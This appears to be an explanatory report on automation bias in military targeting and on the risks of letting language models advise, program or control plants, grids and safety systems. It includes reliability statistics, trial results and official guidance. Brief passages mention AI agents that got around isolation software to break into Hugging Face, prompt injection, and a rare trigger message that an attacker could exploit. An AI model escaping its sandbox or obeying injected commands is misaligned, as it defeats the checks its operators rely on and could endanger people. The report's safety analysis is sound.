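*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2024) examined who relies too much on automated advice, which is called automation bias, and who wrongly rejects it. The study tested 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China. Participants identified aircraft as belonging to their own side or an enemy. They then received advice, described as coming from either an AI system or a human analyst, and could change their answers.

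Participants who knew least about AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those with a little knowledge relied on it too much, and this tendency levelled off among those who knew most. The difficulty of the task and participants' confidence in themselves also affected whether they changed their answers. A short introductory course on AI could therefore make officers trust it more without making them better at spotting its errors. The participants were members of the public and no lives depended on their answers, so the study doesn't measure how often trained soldiers would rely on AI too much.

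*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook et al., 2024) describes a simulated drone mission in which participants judged whether people in briefly shown images were enemies or civilians. A robot then agreed or disagreed with them at random. Participants made the final decision, but they reversed their choice in well over half of the cases where the robot disagreed, and their accuracy fell from about 70% to about 50%.

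Trained crews can also rely too much on a machine. In March 2003, an American Patriot air-defence battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado aircraft and killed both crew members. The system, which did not use a language model, had classified the aircraft as an incoming missile, and a person approved the launch. A British inquiry found that the operators had about a minute to decide and had been trained to react quickly and trust the system.

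Time limits also matter for target lists. Suppose software proposes 1,000 targets in a day, of which 100 are wrong, and ten officers each spend 12 hours checking them, an average of about seven minutes per target. If they catch 80% of the errors, 20 wrong targets remain. If they become tired or too trusting and catch 30%, 70 remain. The software is attractive because it is fast, but doubling the number of proposals without adding officers halves the time for each check, which weakens the safeguard.

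Language models may create a further difficulty because they can write a fluent justification for each proposal. The studies of chains of thought found that the reasons a model writes may not be the ones that produced its answer. An officer who reads a convincing argument that a building is a missile store may feel better informed without having seen any more evidence for it.

An army could improve its chances of catching a model's errors by having a second analyst examine the original images before seeing the model's proposal. It could also plant known errors among the proposals and record how many the officers catch. Owen Daniels of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology told Military Times that service members need to recognise when they shouldn't delegate a decision, instead of defaulting to a machine's judgement. That takes training, time and permission to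 reject the machine's advice, even when a commander wants a faster answer.

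## Language models in power, water and other critical systems

Engineers who design chemical plants and power stations try not to make one person the last safeguard against an accident, as an officer who checks a model's list of targets may be before an attack. An operator may be tired, busy or too slow, so the engineers install a separate safety system that shuts equipment down automatically. The danger of connecting a language model to such equipment therefore depends on which part of the plant the model controls and what else would prevent an accident if it made a mistake.

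### How industrial control works

Suppose a tank has to stay at a steady pressure. A sensor measures the pressure, a controller compares the reading with the target, and a valve opens or closes to reduce the difference. The controller is usually a small, rugged computer that runs the same short program many times a second. Many of these programs use a method called PID control, which sets the valve according to

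u = K₁·e + K₂·∫e dt + K₃·de/dt,

where e is the gap between the target and the reading. The three terms respond to the present gap, the gap accumulated so far and the speed at which the gap is changing. Engineers choose the constants K₁, K₂ and K₃ for each process. With badly chosen constants, the valve may swing back and forth or respond too slowly.

Operators supervise many controllers from a control room, where they change targets, respond to alarms and take over when something unusual happens. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) with partners in six other countries. It sorts a plant's equipment and networks into levels, with sensors and valves at level 0, controllers at level 1, supervision at levels 2 and 3, and office networks at levels 4 and 5. According to the guidance, plants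 typically use predictive models trained on sensor data at the lower levels and language models in the office networks.

The safety system has its own sensor, logic unit and valve or switch. In its overview of the safety standard IEC 61508, the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC, 2022) gives the example of a valve that has to open within two seconds to prevent a rupture when the pressure in a vessel rises to 2.6 bar. On most days the safety system does nothing. Engineers use the word "demand" for each occasion when it has to act.

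### Four places for a language model

A model that advises an operator might read the alarms and suggest that a pump is failing. The suggestion has no effect until the operator acts on it, so the main risk is that the operator believes bad advice. CISA recommends training staff to check a model's output against other evidence, such as vibration readings or their own observations.

A model can also write the controller's program. Engineers can test the program before they install it, and the model plays no part once the program is running. The danger is that a mistake stays hidden until unusual conditions expose it. IEC cites a British study of 34 incidents involving control systems, which traced 44% to the specification, 15% to design and implementation, and 20% to changes made after the system entered service. The study is small and predates language models, but it suggests that a model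 could cause trouble by correctly implementing a faulty specification, or by making changes so easy that engineers make more of them.

Choosing the constants of a PID controller is a more limited version of this job. *A Physics-Informed Framework for PID Tuning of Chemical Processes* (2026) reports that large models found acceptable settings for 75% to 89% of 100 simpler simulated processes and 77% to 79% of 100 more complex ones. According to the paper, these results do not show that the models are ready for a real plant, where sensors are noisy and valves have limits, and every setting a model proposes should still be checked separately.

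In a third arrangement, the model issues commands while the plant is running. *Integrating Large Language Model Agents with Digital Twins for Industrial Autonomous Systems* (2026) describes software that turns plant data into text descriptions of events, passes them to agents and sends the agents' commands to the equipment. Refusal training offers little protection here, because a command such as "set pump 2 to 80%" looks the same whether it is routine or would burst a pipe. A wrong command also takes effect immediately, and the problem can grow before an operator notices.

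Replacing the safety system with a language model is the riskiest choice, because the safety system is there to catch mistakes made elsewhere. In an example from IEC, a plant without a safety system would have a fatal accident about once in 10 years, and a system that reduces the risk by a factor of 80 makes that once in 800 years. A language model could also run the plant, with a second copy of it as the safety system. If the second copy misread half of the situations that misled the first, a fatal accident would happen about once in 20 years, however well the second copy did in tests on other situations. Refusing to act would also be a failure if the safety system needed to open a valve.

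### Trials with heaters

In *Autonomous Control Leveraging LLMs*, Vyas and Mercangöz (2025) tested language models on real equipment, though only on two small laboratory heaters. The task was to keep the heaters' average temperature at a target while a fan cooled one of them. GPT-3.5 proposed power settings, and other agents checked each proposal and prompted the model for corrections.

A decision took 34 seconds on average, with a range of 11 to 73 seconds. The average temperature error was about 35% larger than with an ordinary PID controller on the real heaters, and about three times as large in a simulation of them. The paper's abstract calls the performance similar. That is reasonable for the real heaters on the paper's other error measure, where the gap was 11%, but not for the simulation.

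The delay also made the decisions worse. The heaters stayed at their previous setting while the model worked, so its decisions were based on outdated temperatures. In the simulation, the researchers paused the heaters for 30 seconds at a time to let the model finish, but a chemical reaction can't be paused.

Some of the models' mistakes were in basic physics. In one case, a model gave both heaters equal power although one was already hotter. In another, it ignored the heat that escapes into the room. In one comparison, the model predicted that the temperature would rise by 3.7 degrees between the third and the thirtieth second, but the calculated rise was about half a degree. Companies have since released much stronger models, which would probably make fewer of these mistakes. But a model that writes a long chain of thought to get the physics right takes longer to answer.

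A smaller model on a local computer can respond faster. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Closed-Loop Control with Rule-Aligned Small Language Models and Multi-Agent Self-Correction*, trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters to heat and cool a simulated room. The average delay was 3.84 seconds. In 30 experiments of 500 steps each, the model's choices agreed with a set of expert rules 91.5% of the time, compared with 39.5% before training. Vyas and Mercangöz are co-authors, so the study doesn't independently confirm their work.

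The good temperature control in this study is little evidence of the model's ability. At each step, the checking software worked out the correct action from the rules and compared it with the model's choice. If the two still differed after several attempts, the published algorithm used the action from the rules. The rules alone would therefore have produced the same actions without the delay. Wang and colleagues hope to use such models where operators change their instructions in ordinary language and no complete set of rules exists. There, the checker would have to determine whether an action is safe without a correct action to compare it with, which is much harder.

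Even a 3.84-second delay is too long for a pressure valve that has to open within two seconds. The same delay matters much less when heating a room, which takes minutes.

### Trials on simulated power grids

Grid operators have to respond when a fault pushes voltages or power flows outside their limits. In two studies, agents attempted this job on simulated networks, with very different results.

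*Grid-Agent* (2025) reports that Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4.1 resolved the problems in every test. A much smaller model, GPT-4.1-nano, did worse, possibly because it almost never cut customers' demand, even when a case required it.

In *LLMs and Agentic AI Systems for Smart Grids* (2026), an agent fully repaired 17 of 39 faults (43.6%). It repaired eight of 13 on a network with 14 connection points, six of 13 on one with 30, and three of 13 on one with 57. Real transmission grids can have thousands. With so few faults, chance may explain part of the decline on larger networks, but the agent also ran out of permitted steps on them.

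The agent's partial repairs still helped, since the total number of limit violations fell from 497 to 237. The researchers counted these violations with a conventional grid simulation after the agent had finished, so the agent could not get credit for repairs it only claimed to have made. The two studies used different faults and software, and the success rate from either one is of little use for predicting how an agent would perform on another network.

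None of these trials put a language model in charge of a working plant or a public grid. They show that models can operate such equipment to some degree, but not that they fail rarely enough for a safety system. Even a perfect score, like the one in *Grid-Agent*, is weak evidence of such a low failure rate unless it comes from a very large number of tests.

### How many trials a safety claim needs

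IEC 61508 defines four safety integrity levels (SILs) according to how much a safety system reduces risk. To reduce risk by a factor of 1,000, a system that acts only on demand must fail on no more than one demand in 1,000.

Testing can support such a claim only with a large number of trials. If a system fails on each demand with probability p, the chance that it gets through n independent trials without a failure is (1 − p)^n. To rule out a value of p with 95% confidence, that chance has to be 5% or less. Setting (1 − p)^n = 0.05 and solving for p gives

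p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n,

because −ln 0.05 is almost exactly 3. A run of 3,000 trials without a failure therefore supports a failure rate below about one in 1,000. If one trial fails, the tester needs about 4,750 in total to make the same claim.

| Level | Allowed failures per demand | Failure-free trials needed to enter the band |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | about 30 |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | about 300 |
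| SIL 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | about 3,000 |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | about 30,000 |

Passing these trials would not be enough for certification, because the standard also sets requirements for the specification, design, later modifications and staff competence. A safety integrity level (SIL) applies to a complete safety function, from the sensor to the valve, so no supplier could sell a language model that is SIL 3 by itself.

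*Natural-Language to SysMLv2 Translation via Conformance-Driven Iterative Refinement* (2026) calculates the failure rate that a perfect test score can support, using a system unrelated to plant control. Language models translated plain-language descriptions into a formal engineering language. Only 51% of first attempts followed the formal language's rules, but all 604 cases did after a checker reported the errors and the models tried again. This result supports a failure rate below about 0.5%, and only for the mix of descriptions and models in the test.

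Even at 34 seconds per decision, 3,000 trials would take only a little over a day. It is harder to make the trials resemble the demands the system will face.

### Why the sum is hard to apply

Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, sets out the calculation's assumptions. Trials must occur as often as they would in real use, and one result must not affect the next. The system must stay the same and start each trial in the same condition. Someone must also be able to tell reliably whether it failed.

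Engineers can test a pressure switch across its whole range because it receives only one number. A language model might receive alarm messages, maintenance notes and an operator's hurried question, and nobody can list all the combinations. Zhao points out that a change in wording can alter a model's behaviour even when the task is the same. Trials may also affect one another through the conversation history, so 2,000 results can contain much less information than 2,000 independent ones.

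A benchmark of difficult questions may find many faults that rarely cause failures, and so give little idea of how often the system will fail. Zhao cites a study of nine large IBM software products, in which about a third of the known faults each caused a failure only about once in 5,000 years of use. Removing 100 of these faults would prevent one failure every 50 years, while removing a single fault that causes a failure every five years would prevent ten times as many. Testers can include dangerous situations more often than they would normally occur and then weight the results to correct for it, but they have to know how common each situation is.

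The system must also stay the same, but companies replace language models every few months. A new version may be better on average and still be worse at handling one plant's particular faults, so the operator would have to repeat the trials or show why the old ones still apply. An operator could avoid this by keeping one version on a local computer, but would miss later improvements.

The calculation does not cover deliberate attacks. Suppose a model gives a dangerous command in response to one unusual message in a million. In ordinary use, it would easily satisfy SIL 4. But an attacker who discovers that message can send it every time, raising the failure rate to 100%. Zhao therefore treats security as a separate claim that needs its own evidence. CISA lists prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that a model reads, among the risks of connecting AI to industrial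 equipment. Attackers can also use models, as in the simulated attacks on industrial networks described earlier.

### Official guidance and law

The December 2025 guidance from CISA and its partners says language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in industrial settings, because AI may not be reliable enough to make critical decisions on its own and can invent plausible but false information.

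The agencies accept other uses under conditions. They advise operators to:

- ask first whether an established technology would do the job;
- limit active control by AI unless a human is in the loop;
- send data out of the plant's network to the model, without giving the model a permanent connection back in;
- keep a way to return to conventional automation or manual control;
- record the AI system's actions under an identity of its own, so that investigators can tell them from a person's.

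The advice is voluntary and predates the models of 2026. Better models might weaken the argument about false information, but the objections about delay and missing safety certification would remain until someone produced evidence to answer them.

Standards bodies are working out what that evidence should be. According to BSI, the British standards organisation, the draft specification ISO/IEC TS 22440 covers AI inside a safety function, AI used to design one, and conventional safety functions that guard a system run by AI. ISS's *ISO/IEC CD TS 22440-3* shows that Part 3, which contains worked examples, was still a committee draft when its comment period closed on April 11, 2026.

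The European Union's binding AI Act classes an AI system as high-risk if its supplier intends it as a safety component in running critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. This category may well include a model whose failure could endanger people, but probably not one that summarises maintenance reports. Suppliers of high-risk systems must manage their risks, keep logs, make human oversight possible and achieve suitable accuracy and robustness, though the Act sets no maximum failure rate.

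These duties were due to apply from August 2, 2026. An amending law that entered into force on July 27 postponed them to December 2, 2027, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). For AI built into products that other EU safety laws cover, such as machinery, the date is now August 2, 2028.

### The case for using them

Supporters point to a shortage of skilled staff. Vyas and Mercangöz cite an industry estimate that 2.1 million American manufacturing jobs could go unfilled by 2030. They also argue that people handle rare faults badly. An operator has little time, may never have seen the fault, and may face hundreds of alarms at once. A language model can read the alarms, the manual and the maintenance history together and suggest a likely cause within a minute.

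This is a good argument for using a model as an adviser but a weaker one for giving it control, because testers have the fewest examples of rare faults. A staff shortage could also get worse if the remaining operators stop practising. CISA warns that people who rely heavily on AI may lose the manual skills they need when it fails. People may also accept AI advice too readily, as in the experiments on military decisions.

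Models might do better at planning a recovery than at controlling a heater from moment to moment. Vyas and Mercangöz also gave models randomly generated maps of a machine's possible states and asked for a permitted route from a fault back to normal operation. GPT-4o found one on its first attempt in 80% to 100% of cases, depending on the size of the map, and succeeded in every case after a checker pointed out its errors. However, an ordinary search program would find the shortest route every time, so a model is useful only when no map exists. The checker could not verify the model's route in that case, because it needs the map to do so.

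### Limiting the harm

The simplest protection is a fixed limit on commands. Software between the model and a pump might accept only speeds from 40% to 80% and discard everything else. This works however persuasive or confused the model is, but it checks each command separately. A model that switched between 40% and 80% every few seconds could damage the pipes while staying within the limits, so engineers also need to limit how fast the speed can change.

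The limits are useful only if the model can't alter them. The agents that broke into Hugging Face had first got around software meant to isolate them. A limit in the controller's own program, on a network the model can't reach, is harder to remove than one in the model's harness. A spring-loaded relief valve is even harder for a model to disable because it has no software.

An independent shutdown system adds protection as long as it doesn't rely on the language model or share the model's sensors or network connection. If both systems use the same gauge, a fault in it could cause both to fail.

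Human approval suits slow decisions, such as tomorrow's pumping schedule. For quick ones, the plant needs a rule for what to do if the model doesn't produce a good answer in time. In the design by Vyas and Mercangöz, the model gets a fixed number of attempts to produce an action that passes the checks in a simulation. If they all fail, a cautious conventional program or a human operator takes over. A limit in seconds would be safer than a limit on attempts, because the delays varied so much.

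Safety shutdowns and limits on commands protect some systems better than others. A chemical reactor is usually safest when it is off, so unnecessary shutdowns cost money but rarely kill anyone. A hospital's electricity supply and a city's water supply have no such safe state, because cutting them off is harmful. An agent controlling them could do serious damage by sending commands that are within every limit, or by triggering a shutdown.
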